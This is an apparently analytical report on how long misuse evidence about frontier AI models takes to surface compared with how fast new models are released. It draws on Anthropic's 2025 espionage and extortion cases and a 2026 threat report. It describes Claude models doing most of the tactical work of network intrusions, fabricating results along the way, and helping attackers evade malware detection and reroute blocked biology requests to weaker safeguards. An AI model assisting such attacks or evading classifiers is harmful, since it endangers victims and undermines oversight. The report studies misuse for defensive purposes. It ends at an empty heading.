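# When evidence of AI misuse arrives after the next model is out

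## How models are released and how misuse evidence is produced

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build frontier models under the names Claude, GPT and Gemini. Since mid-2025, Anthropic and OpenAI have each replaced their best publicly available model about every nine weeks on average.

Most people use these models for ordinary work such as programming or writing, but some use them to run frauds, break into computer networks or look for help with weapons. Misuse evidence is information from real use showing that people tried to cause harm with a model, how they did it and how far they got. Developers need it to decide which accounts to close and which safeguards to tighten. Governments, customers and outside researchers need it to judge how much danger a given generation of models adds. Noticing the misuse,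 reconstructing it and writing it up can easily take longer than nine weeks, and the evidence then describes a model that its developer has already replaced.

### How a frontier model reaches users

Developers train a model, test it and build safeguards around it before they release it. They may also use it internally first. Anthropic, for example, deployed Claude Opus 4.6 among its own staff before any customer had access, according to its *Risk Report* (2026).

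The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had examined more than 30 frontier systems by the end of 2025. The test methods in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) include automatically graded question sets, simulated environments in which the model has to act, and expert attacks on the model's safeguards. The institute also studies how much a model adds to what its users can do, which safety researchers call uplift when the aim is harmful.

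The developer publishes a system card with the model, which reports its test results and describes the safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 is dated 30 June 2026, the day the model went on sale. A document finished on launch day cannot cover how the public misused the model. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which assess catastrophic risk from all its models in scope, can cover such misuse, but they come out only every three to six months.

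At launch, the model becomes available through the developer's apps, its API (the interface other companies' software uses to call the model) and often large cloud platforms. The safeguards go live at the same time. Many are classifiers, separate programs that flag or block dangerous inputs or outputs. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer queries on some topics in place of the new one.

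Pre-release tests cannot replace evidence of misuse, partly because safeguards that look strong still have holes. The AI Security Institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, although its experts needed forty times as much effort to get past the safeguards of one model as past those of another released six months apart. After a model is released, outsiders also keep improving scaffolds, the software around a model that lets it use tools or split a task into steps. On a standard test of software engineering, the best scaffolds raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024. The institute saw this advantage shrink during 2025 and could not tell whether the change would last. Where the advantage persists, an attacker in the third month after release may be using a much stronger system than the one the testers measured.

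*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes existing frameworks for anticipating misuse as immature, because what a frontier system can do depends on its context, the prompts and the tools that people connect to it. It adds that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios. Tests are still indispensable because they come before any harm and can cover dangers that nobody has yet attempted. But they do not show how many people are attempting misuse, or how skilled and successful those people are.

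### The release calendar

The dates below come from Anthropic's *Release notes* and OpenAI's *Changelog*, except the date for GPT-6.2 Astra, which comes from endoflife.date, a site that tracks when software products are released and retired. For these two developers, the table includes only models that were the most capable ones open to all customers at launch. The OpenAI dates are API release dates; endoflife.date lists GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 one day earlier.

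For Google, the table mostly gives the latest date by which a model was in use, so it gives no intervals. Customers complained in *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a thread on Google's forum, that developers had until 9 March 2026 to move to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Gemini 3.5 Flash was available by 24 June, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Release notes* (2026), a copy of Google's changelog. The date for Gemini 4 Neon comes from Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, and the date for Gemini 3.5 Pro also comes from Google Cloud.

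| Developer | Model | Release | Days until the next model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 75 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 55 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 56 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 73 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 70 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 42 |
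| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 12 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 84 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 69 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 98 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 28 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 84 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 50 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 24 April 2026 | 76 |
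| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July 2026 | 56 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 75 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | by 9 March 2026 | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Flash | by 24 June 2026 | – |
| Google | Gemini 3.5 Pro | by early September 2026 | – |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | after 17 November 2026 | – |

The median interval between releases is 69 days for Anthropic and 75 for OpenAI. Claude Opus 4.8 was replaced after only twelve days, which was probably too short a time to start and finish an investigation into its misuse. The table leaves out cheaper models and those with restricted access, so the full pace of releases is faster than the table shows. Counting these models, Anthropic had launches on 18 days between May 2025 and November 2026, or roughly one a month.

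### From misuse to a published report

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes the work of the company's investigators in six steps (detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share), all of which come after somebody has misused the model.

Misuse may not begin as soon as a model is released. People who mean harm need access, then time to learn what the model will do for them and build tools around it. The relevant measure is exposure time, which is how long the model has been open to the users whose misuse is in question. Counting from the release date can overstate it. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026, but customers then lost access until Anthropic restored it on 1 July. Claude Mythos 5, also launched on 9 June, went only to participants in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme, so a summer without misuse would have been little evidence of what criminals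 might do with it.

Anthropic's leads on misuse come from its detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources. An automatic tool can flag a request as it arrives, whereas an outside tip may come only after a victim notices something. Cyber misuse is hard to spot because individual requests can look like legitimate security work. Detection also depends on records. Some business customers use Claude under a zero data retention arrangement, but for Fable 5 and its successors Anthropic requires 30 days' retention unless it expressly authorises an exception. Thirty days is less than half the median interval between its flagship releases, so the earliest records of a slow campaign may be gone by the time anybody looks for them.

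An investigator then has to work out which accounts belong together, what the people behind them wanted and how far they got. Identifying which model they used can also take some effort. OpenAI's API name chat-latest points to whatever model ChatGPT is currently running, and OpenAI announced four updates to it between late May and early October 2026. Misuse can also come through a company that resells access and has many customers behind one account. Anthropic did not introduce user profiles, which let such a company mark which customer made each request, until October 2026. Attributing the misuse to a particular group or state may take even longer. An account can be banned without attribution, but in a case like the 2025 espionage campaign run through Claude, attribution is a large part of why the evidence matters to governments.

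Bans can be very quick. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. That is about 63,000 a day, too many for a person to have investigated each one. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same period, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans. A ban by itself is therefore weak evidence, because it shows that an account tripped a rule but often not what its owner was trying to do. In a serious case, investigators may also have a reason to delay a ban, since it would alert the people behind the account that they had been noticed.

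Changing the safeguards is slower, because a tighter classifier also blocks more people with legitimate purposes. In September 2026, Anthropic resumed charging for requests that its safeguards refuse before the model produces any output, but only in categories where it had measured few false alarms. Those categories included biology but not cybersecurity, which suggests that safeguards are harder to tighten for cybersecurity than for biology.

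The threat report, a developer's published account of misuse it has found and stopped, comes last. The developer may first have to warn victims, agree with the authorities on what to withhold, and remove details that would help imitators. It may also hold several cases for a single publication. Anthropic promises regular reports on its *Threat Intelligence* page but does not state there how often they will appear. It publishes ban figures every six months. The page with the figures for January to June 2026 is dated 23 July, 203 days after the first of the bans it counts. Anthropic does not break these figures down by model, so they cannot show whether a new release increased or reduced misuse.

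### The evidence lag

The evidence lag is the time from a model's release until misuse evidence about it can inform a decision. In full, it is the sum of the stages:

evidence lag = time until misuse begins + time to detect it + time to investigate and attribute it + time to ban accounts and change safeguards + time to publish

Stages can overlap, for instance when a ban happens during an investigation, and the shared days count only once. Some decisions can be made before the later stages are complete.

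Let *r* be the model's release date, *s* the release date of its successor and *e* the date on which the evidence becomes usable. The evidence is late when

*e* − *r* > *s* − *r*

The left side is the evidence lag, and the right side is how long the model was its developer's newest. Since *r* appears on both sides, the condition is equivalent to *e* falling after *s*. Keeping *r* in the formula makes it possible to compare the lag in a particular case with the intervals between releases.

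Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer releases a model on day 0 and its successor on day 65.

| Stage (all figures invented) | Days taken | Days since release |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse begins | 25 | 25 |
| The developer detects it | 15 | 40 |
| Investigation and attribution | 20 | 60 |
| Bans and changes to safeguards | 10 | 70 |
| Writing and publishing the report | 65 | 135 |

Whether this evidence is late depends on who needs it. The internal lag ends on day 60, when the developer knows what happened, five days before the successor's release. The public lag ends on day 135, when outsiders know. By then the successor has been out for 70 days, and if the developer has kept up its pace, a third model has already replaced it.

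The two lags harm different decisions. During the internal lag, accounts stay open, gaps in classifiers remain, and the developer may choose safeguards for the next model without knowing how people got around the last ones. During the public lag, outsiders don't know about the case, even if the developer dealt with it completely months earlier. Security teams cannot search their own networks for traces of the same attack, other developers do not know to look for the same people among their users, and legislators and researchers cannot check the new system card against what happened to the previous model. Some outsiders learn sooner, because Anthropic shares findings with governments and threat intelligence partners when it considers them relevant.

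The formula is lenient in one way: a developer settles most of a successor's safeguards while still testing the model, so the five days to spare in the example would be of little use in practice. It is harsh in another, because misuse that begins on day 60 of a 65-day interval will almost certainly produce late evidence, however good the investigators are. A long lag therefore does not prove that the investigators worked slowly.

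### Superseded and retired models

Old models generally stay available for about a year after new ones arrive, so late evidence matters more than it would if they disappeared immediately. A superseded model is one whose developer has released a more capable successor, whether or not the older model is still on offer. A retired model is one that its developer no longer offers. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* also distinguishes legacy models, which receive no more updates, from deprecated models, which still work but which the company no longer recommends.

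Developers announce model retirements in advance so that customers can adapt their software. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI gives at least six months for generally available models and at least three months for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster retirement. The table compares the retirement dates of five superseded models with the release dates of their successors.

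| Model | Successor released | Retirement date | Days available after the successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 5 August 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 314 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 29 September 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 310 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 371 |
| GPT-5 | 13 November 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 393 |
| GPT-5.1 | 11 December 2025 | 1 April 2027 | 476 |

Other models last longer. OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and will shut it down on 14 January 2027. It has set no shutdown date for GPT-5.2, which it superseded in March 2026. Google's dates vary more. A customer's post on Google's forum, *Supervised fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Pro endpoints*, gave 17 October 2026 as the listed shutdown date for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Google can shut down preview versions with about two weeks' notice.

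While a superseded model is still available, the developer can act on evidence of its misuse by closing accounts, adjusting the model's classifiers or retiring it sooner. The older model is sometimes also part of the newer one's defences. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8, by then superseded, answer some of the queries that it did not want Fable 5 to handle, so a person who discovered how to misuse Opus 4.8 might also have discovered a weakness in Fable 5's protection.

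Retirement narrows these options but does not always end the model's use. Amazon's Bedrock platform and the Google-managed version of Claude on Google Cloud set their own retirement schedules, so a Claude model can remain in service there after Anthropic has withdrawn it. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity to customers who want to keep a model past its shutdown date. Models with published weights, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, run on other people's machines, so the developer cannot recall them. On Anthropic's own platforms, requests to Claude Opus 4 have returned an error since 15 June 2026, so misuse evidence that first emerges after that date can no longer improve safeguards for that model's ordinary customers.

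## The 2025 espionage campaign set against the Claude release calendar

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code to break into company and government networks. Claude Code is a programming tool in which the model runs commands and works through long tasks with little supervision. Anthropic labelled the group GTG-1002 and judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored it. Anthropic made the case public on 13 November 2025 in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which gives enough dates to measure much of the evidence lag.

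The group went after roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work of carrying out the attacks by itself. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In a shorter post published with the report, Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six important decisions per hacking campaign.

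Anthropic inferred the percentage from the speed, volume and pattern of the requests, but does not explain whether it counted requests, tasks or hours. Two examples in the full report give a rough idea of the proportions, with Claude working for one to six hours and a person then spending two to twenty minutes on review. Claude invented some of its results, so the operators had to check them.

### From detection to publication

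Anthropic investigated for ten days after detecting the activity. During that time it banned accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It published its findings about seven weeks later.

Because Anthropic gives the detection date only as mid-September, the table assumes 15 September.

| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since detection |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.1 | −41 |
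| 15 September (assumed) | Anthropic detects the campaign | 0 |
| 25 September | The ten-day investigation ends | 10 |
| 29 September | Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14 |
| 13 November | Anthropic publishes the case | 59 |
| 24 November | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 |

Any day from 11 to 20 September would fit the description. Publication therefore came 54 to 63 days after detection, and the investigation ended between 21 and 30 September. It probably ended before Sonnet 4.5 came out, but if it ended on 30 September, that was one day after the release.

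Preparing and publishing the report took 49 of the 59 days, by far the longest of the stages with published dates. Anthropic does not say when the campaign began, so outsiders cannot tell how long the group worked unnoticed. They also cannot tell when the safeguards changed. By November, Anthropic had improved its classifiers for cyber misuse and was still prototyping an early detection system, but the improved classifiers could have gone live at any point in the preceding two months.

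### The missing model name

In its report, Anthropic refers only to "Claude" and "Claude Code", and Claude Code can run several models. Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 were all available in mid-September, and the group may have used more than one of them. Sonnet 4.5 came out two weeks later, so the group cannot have used it in the activity that Anthropic first detected.

The evidence lag depends heavily on which model it was:

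| If the group used | Days from release to detection | Days to end of investigation | Days to publication | Days as Anthropic's newest flagship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 41 | 51 | 100 | 55 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 116 | 126 | 175 | 75 |

If the model was Opus 4.1, the internal lag was 51 days, so Anthropic knew just before the successor arrived on day 55. If it was Opus 4, Anthropic had already replaced the model 41 days before it noticed anything. Sonnet 4 came out on the same day as Opus 4, so its lag would be equally long. In every case, the public lag was longer than the model's time as the newest flagship.

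The group had built its own software around Claude, and building it may have taken longer than the 41 days Opus 4.1 had been on sale. The group could have started with an older model and switched.

Without the model's name, readers cannot check whether the tests in its system card gave any warning. They also cannot tell whether the attackers achieved more than in earlier cases because they had a better model or because they had become better at using it. These explanations call for different responses, since only the first implies that the next release will make matters worse. Opus 4 stayed on sale until June 2026, and its customers, like everyone else outside Anthropic, could not tell whether the spies had used it.

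One reason to withhold the model's name is that it might direct imitators to a model that others had already learned to misuse. Anthropic evidently came to think that some detail was safe to publish, since its September 2026 threat report named the model families involved (Anthropic, 2026).

### What outsiders could check

Anthropic named no victims and published no technical indicators, such as network addresses, that other defenders could search for in their own systems. It also did not give its evidence for blaming the Chinese state. A security team reading the report in November learned that such a campaign was possible and roughly how the group had organised it, but could not use the report to find out whether it had been a target.

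The figures are equally hard to verify. Anthropic first reported that the attack made thousands of requests per second. On 14 November, the day after publication, it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. Outsiders had no logs to check either version. The estimate that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work rests on the same unpublished data.

Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the story. It used the report to urge security teams to adopt AI for defence, and described how much its own investigators had relied on Claude. But it also admitted that spies had used Claude to break into networks, and that Claude had fabricated information in the process. The campaign's existence therefore seems much more certain than the exact split of work between Claude and its operators.

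Some of the missing detail may have reached the people who needed it most, since Anthropic says it notified the authorities and industry partners and shared information with affected organisations where appropriate. This reasonably answers the complaint about victims and indicators, because such details are often shared privately. It does less to justify leaving out the model version and the start date, which Anthropic could probably have published without exposing any victim.

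### What Anthropic published about the successor

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 two weeks after the detection. In the model's system card, the company reported that red teamers, experts who probe a model for dangerous abilities, had judged it "unable to conduct mostly-autonomous or advanced cyber operations". Anthropic had also tested the model on simulated networks of 25 to 50 machines. On five of these networks, neither Sonnet 4.5 nor any earlier model obtained any critical assets. Sonnet 4.5 also scored close to zero on the hardest of 23 challenges developed with the security company Irregular.

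The Sonnet 4.5 card's sections on cyber capabilities and malicious coding do not mention any real campaign, yet Anthropic had probably just finished investigating one in which an older Claude model did most of the tactical work. Sonnet 4.5 matched or beat its predecessors on almost all of the cyber tests.

When the case became public in November, some readers concluded that the system card had understated what the model could do. Others pointed out that the operators had relied mostly on ordinary open-source security tools, so the campaign could have been largely automated without being advanced. Anthropic was also mainly asking whether the model could contribute to a catastrophe, which is a much higher threshold than a handful of intrusions. These are fair points about the word "advanced", but "mostly-autonomous" is harder to reconcile with a campaign in which Claude did at least 80% of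 the tactical work, even allowing for human approval of the main steps.

Test conditions probably explain part of the gap. The attackers had built a system around the model and could try it on about 30 targets, and they needed to breach only a few. Anthropic had warned in the card that better scaffolding, looser limits and repeated attempts might reveal abilities that existing tests missed.

It is not public whether the people who wrote the card knew about the investigation. If they did, the evidence of misuse could have changed the card's wording, but it would not have triggered any required step. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties safeguards to what a model can do, had no formal threshold for cyber capabilities. The company had also decided that Sonnet 4.5 was not "notably more capable" than its predecessors in the policy's sense, so the policy did not require a comprehensive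 assessment.

The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5*, does not mention the campaign either. Four days after the launch, Anthropic published *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025), a post on the new model's security uses. It covered an extortion case from the summer and espionage against telecommunications networks by a group resembling Chinese state hackers. The post did not name GTG-1002, and the espionage may well have been an earlier case. The full account of the campaign appeared 41 days after the post.

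### The extortion case of summer 2025

The extortion case had appeared in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). A criminal whom the company labelled GTG-2002 used Claude Code to steal data and then threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. In about a month, the thefts potentially affected at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The ransom notes demanded between $75,000 and $500,000.

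Anthropic published the report on 27 August 2025. By then it had banned the accounts, shared technical indicators with partners and begun developing a classifier for this kind of activity. The report does not include a detection date or a model version.

The public dates for the extortion case do not fit together well. In its November report on GTG-1002, Anthropic wrote that it had identified the case in June. Enterprise Security Tech's *Anthropic Disrupts AI-Powered Extortion Campaign Leveraging Its Claude Chatbot* placed the operation in July. In its August report, Anthropic wrote that the 17 organisations had been affected "in just the last month", and The Japan Times (2025) repeated the phrase on 28 August as if it meant the month before publication. If June is right, the phrase must refer to an earlier month, perhaps the last one before Anthropic stopped the operation.

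The table shows the intervals for both possible months, with the espionage campaign for comparison. The next flagship model after the extortion case was Opus 4.1, released on 5 August.

| Interval in days | Extortion, if identified in June | Extortion, if identified in July | Espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| From identification to the next flagship | 36–65 | 5–35 | 9–18 |
| From that release to publication | 22 | 22 | 45 |
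| From identification to publication | 58–87 | 27–57 | 54–63 |

In both the extortion case and the espionage campaign, Anthropic knew of the misuse before it released its next flagship model, and the public learned of it after that release. The time from the misused model's release to public disclosure was 97 days if the extortionist used Opus 4, the newest model at the time, and 100 days if the spies used Opus 4.1.

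The August report contained ten case studies, and waiting to publish them together may have delayed some of them. But the November report covered a single case and still came out about two months after detection, so bundling cannot fully explain the delay. Anthropic does not say how long the other steps before publication took.

The first case could in principle have helped Anthropic detect the second. Anthropic published it 19 days before the assumed detection date of GTG-1002, and had started work on the new classifier by then. It is unknown whether that classifier was running in September or whether it helped to catch the spies. Anthropic says only that it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained.

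### Whether faster work would have helped

A faster investigation would not have made the espionage case public before Sonnet 4.5 came out. If Anthropic had finished investigating on the day of detection and taken the same 49 days to publish, the report would have appeared on 3 November, 35 days after the release. If the investigation had taken as long as it did but publication had taken half the time, the report would have appeared around 20 October, three weeks after the release.

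To inform the public before the launch, Anthropic would have had to publish within four days of finishing the investigation. That is very little time for a 13-page report that involves foreign intelligence services and about 30 targets. Anthropic might have been able to publish a few paragraphs disclosing that a group had used Claude Code for largely automated intrusions, naming the model and promising details later. The bans had already alerted the attackers, so secrecy towards them was probably not the main obstacle by then. But an early notice could still have interfered with the authorities' work or led reporters to victims who had not yet secured their networks.

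Earlier detection would not have been enough to get the report out before Opus 4.1's successor either. Anthropic published 59 days after detecting the campaign, so publishing by the successor's release on 29 September would have required detection by 1 August, before Opus 4.1 itself came out on 5 August. At that pace, even misuse of Opus 4.1 detected on its release day would have become public four days after its successor came out.

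On the assumed dates, Anthropic itself had two weeks before the launch to act on the first detection, and four days to act on the finished investigation. Retraining or retesting a model in that time would have been difficult, but Anthropic could have delayed the release, added a paragraph to the system card or watched new accounts more closely.

The report came out 11 days before the next flagship model, Claude Opus 4.5. That was probably too late to influence the model itself, because its API identifier contains the date 1 November 2025. Anthropic's launch post, *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, does not mention the campaign. In the system card, Anthropic lists automated evaluations, uplift trials, expert red teaming and third-party assessments as the kinds of evidence it gathered for the decision on safeguards, but does not list findings from real misuse.

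## Anthropic's September 2026 threat report and the models missing from it

Anthropic's next general threat report came out on 10 September 2026, 301 days after its account of the espionage campaign. In that time, the company released six new flagship models. The report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The people responsible used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, of distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), involved the newer and more capable Fable and Mythos classes.

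Fable 5's absence from the report could mean that the model was much harder to misuse than its predecessors, that people had not had time to misuse it, or that Anthropic had not yet found the misuse.

### What the cases cover

Anthropic sorts its cases into seven areas of harm. Counting each labelled group, biology case and AI company once gives 44 cases.

| Area | Cases | Dates Anthropic gives |
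|---|---|---|
| Cyber operations | 6 | One in spring 2026, the rest undated |
| Influence operations | 9 | A few dates between June 2025 and June 2026 |
| Surveillance | 10 | Disrupted between January and July 2026 |
| Conventional weapons | 6 | One from mid-May 2026, the rest undated |
| Biological misuse | 5 | Mostly May 2026 |
| Scams and fraud | 1 | April 2026 |
| Distillation | 7 | March to July 2026 |

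Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases it had found and warns that they are not typical, so the counts do not show how common each kind of misuse is.

In November 2025, Anthropic described attacks in which Claude did most of the work. By the September 2026 report, this method had spread to every type of attacker Anthropic investigated. One Russian-speaking group targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its AI agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. A lone French-speaking activist broke into at least 14 of 42 targets connected with European politics. In several of the worst break-ins, though, a person directed every step.

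In cases that didn't involve hacking, people mostly used Claude to do work that staff would otherwise do. A consultant in Mali had it design a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The system runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software and test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. A Chinese app studio ran more than 4,700 fake dating profiles and used them to chat with at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

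The September report is more useful to other defenders than the November one. Anthropic published technical indicators, such as web domains and network addresses, for many cases. It also named the model families, but it gave exact versions in only four of the 44 cases, so readers can calculate how old the misused model was only in those four.

Outsiders can confirm parts of Anthropic's account. ReversingLabs, a security company, says it had classified the malware in the Russian espionage case weeks before Anthropic published. In July, Microsoft described the same group's attacks through hotel Wi-Fi. Three US agencies had accused Chinese AI companies of a systematic distillation effort earlier in the week of Anthropic's report, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026). The Chinese government rejected the accusation. Claude's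 part in the espionage is harder to check, because Anthropic holds the record of what the group asked Claude to do.

### How long the operations ran

The August and November 2025 reports were 78 days apart. The gap before the September 2026 report was longer, so a case that Anthropic stopped on 1 December 2025 was published 283 days later, while one it stopped on 31 August 2026 was published after ten days. Anthropic published some findings between the November and September reports, including a first disclosure about distillation in February.

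Anthropic rarely gives both a start and an end date. The table shows the cases in which its dates say something about duration.

| Case | Dates given | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| About 70 fake news sites | Signs of coordination on 11 September 2025 | At least 81 days from those signs to the ban |
| Distillation by Xiaomi | March and April 2026 | 20 days observed |
| Dating apps | April 2026 | Two weeks observed |
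| Activist against European political targets | Spring 2026 | A month on stolen access keys |
| Bird flu research | Found in May 2026 | Several weeks |
| Software for a drone swarm | From mid-May 2026 | At most three and a half months |
| Distillation by Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Up to 92 days |
| Distillation by Zhipu | June and July 2026 | 17 days observed |
| Distillation by DeepSeek | July 2026 | 14 days observed |

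Where the table says "observed", Anthropic counted activity over a set period, and the operation itself may have run for longer.

The fake news sites belonged to a French advertising agency that appears to have sold political influence to clients. Anthropic writes that it detected signs of coordination on 11 September 2025, when the sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Its investigators may have noticed this that day, in which case the public learned of the network 364 days later, or they may have worked out the date afterwards. Either way, Anthropic cannot have shut the operation down before December, because the report lists only activity disrupted from then on.

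### The biology cases

All five biology cases concern working scientists whose research could serve medicine or weapons. Anthropic did not name the institutions or countries and does not claim that the scientists intended harm. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, told The New York Times that the company did not know whether the work in one case was meant for weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) quotes him as calling it "an incredibly nuanced situation".

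| Case | When | Model | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virus research planned at a military institute | May 2026 | Not named | Blocked the requests |
| Bird flu research | Found in May 2026 | Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Kept the work on weaker models |
| Grant application on poxviruses | No date given | Opus 5 | Let it through |
| Venoms | Account banned in May 2026 | Not named | Let most of it through |
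| Toxins | Account banned in May 2026 | Not named | Let most of it through |

Opus 5 came out after Opus 4.8, so the poxvirus case cannot be older than 28 May 2026. Anthropic published the cases from May 102 to 132 days after it learned of them or they ended in a ban.

Anthropic gave its models different safeguards because their test results differed. It says its tests clearly showed that 2025 models such as Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5 were far from being able to give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biological research, so it gave them lighter safeguards, aimed mostly at stopping novices from recreating known weapons. Tests of the current models no longer give the same assurance, so Anthropic launched Fable 5 with restrictions on a much wider range of biology questions.

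The lighter safeguards mattered in the bird flu case. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Sonnet 4 over several weeks and moved to Haiku 4.5 after Anthropic deprecated the older model. Anthropic judges that Claude's help was mainly clerical and that a stronger model would have helped far more. That judgment fits the test results, but no one could have predicted from the tests that somebody doing this kind of research would settle for a weak model. Anthropic found the case about a year after releasing Sonnet 4, and the public heard of it 476 days after the release.

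The classifier let the venom and toxin work through by design. Anthropic built it to stop novices from getting help with known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and these researchers were experts working on new compounds with possible medical uses. In the poxvirus case, a customer of an account reseller had Opus 5 write a complete grant application in about an hour. The classifier did not block the application, which was about weakening a virus. Opus 5, a newer and more capable model than Sonnet 4, had therefore given more substantial help, on work that was also harder to classify as dangerous.

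Anthropic banned the accounts in all five cases. In the military case, it also warned other AI companies and governments, and worked with partners to take down the network the researchers used to reach Claude from a country Anthropic does not serve. The operator returned within days. Within weeks, it was using consumer subscriptions under new identities and had changed its platform to send biology requests to more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the operator presented as a fix for excessive refusals.

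From these cases, Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot reliably tell what an expert intends. It now argues that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology abilities is through programmes for vetted users, and that developers must keep some data to detect any misuse. It also says it used the findings to improve its safeguards. The May findings could have influenced the Fable 5 launch on 9 June, but Anthropic attributes Fable 5's stronger restrictions to the uncertain test results. It is unclear whether the cases affected the launch.

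Anthropic gives some idea of how common such work is. It searched 30 days of activity associated with the state institutions of hostile countries and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

### The models released since November 2025

The table lists the main Claude models that Anthropic released between the two threat reports and how long each had been open to users by the end of August 2026. Opus 5 and Mythos Preview, an earlier model with restricted access, also date from this period.

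| Model | Release | Days open to users | Cases that name it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 281 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 208 | Alibaba, Zhipu |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 138 | Alibaba |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 96 | Zhipu |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | 65 | Zhipu |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | 65, selected users only | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | 63 | – |
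| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | 0 | – |

A dash is weak evidence that a model was not involved, because the report gives no model version for 40 of the 44 cases. Fable and Mythos are the only models that Anthropic explicitly says were not involved in the other cases.

The figures for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 leave out the 19 days when nobody could use them. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. These must have been Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had launched three days earlier. Both returned on 1 July. An executive order from the same month had asked for a voluntary arrangement to give the government early access to top models, and had disclaimed any licensing requirement.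 Lawfare argues that the government had created a licensing system in practice.

Fable 5's exposure time up to the end of August is therefore:

(9 June to 12 June) + (1 July to the end of August) = 3 + 62 = 65 days

Counting from the release date alone would give 84 days. Even 65 days overstates how long people had to build around the model, because few can have built much in its first three days, and anyone who had started lost access after that. The December-to-August period lasted 274 days, so Fable 5 was available for less than a quarter of it.

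Most of the durations in the earlier table are shorter than 65 days, so a similar operation could have run entirely on Fable 5. But it also had to begin early enough for Anthropic to find and stop it by the end of August. If the operation lasted a month, like the activist's on stolen keys, and the investigation took ten days, like Anthropic's into the 2025 espionage campaign, the operation would have had to start by about 23 July, three weeks after Fable 5 returned. An operation lasting 81 days, the minimum for the fake news sites, would have had to start by 12 June, the day Fable 5 was withdrawn.

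Readers can infer even less from the absence of Mythos 5, because only selected organisations had access to it. A Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days with the stated goal of reaching an unreleased Claude model, but Anthropic says every attempt failed.

### Why almost no cases involve Fable

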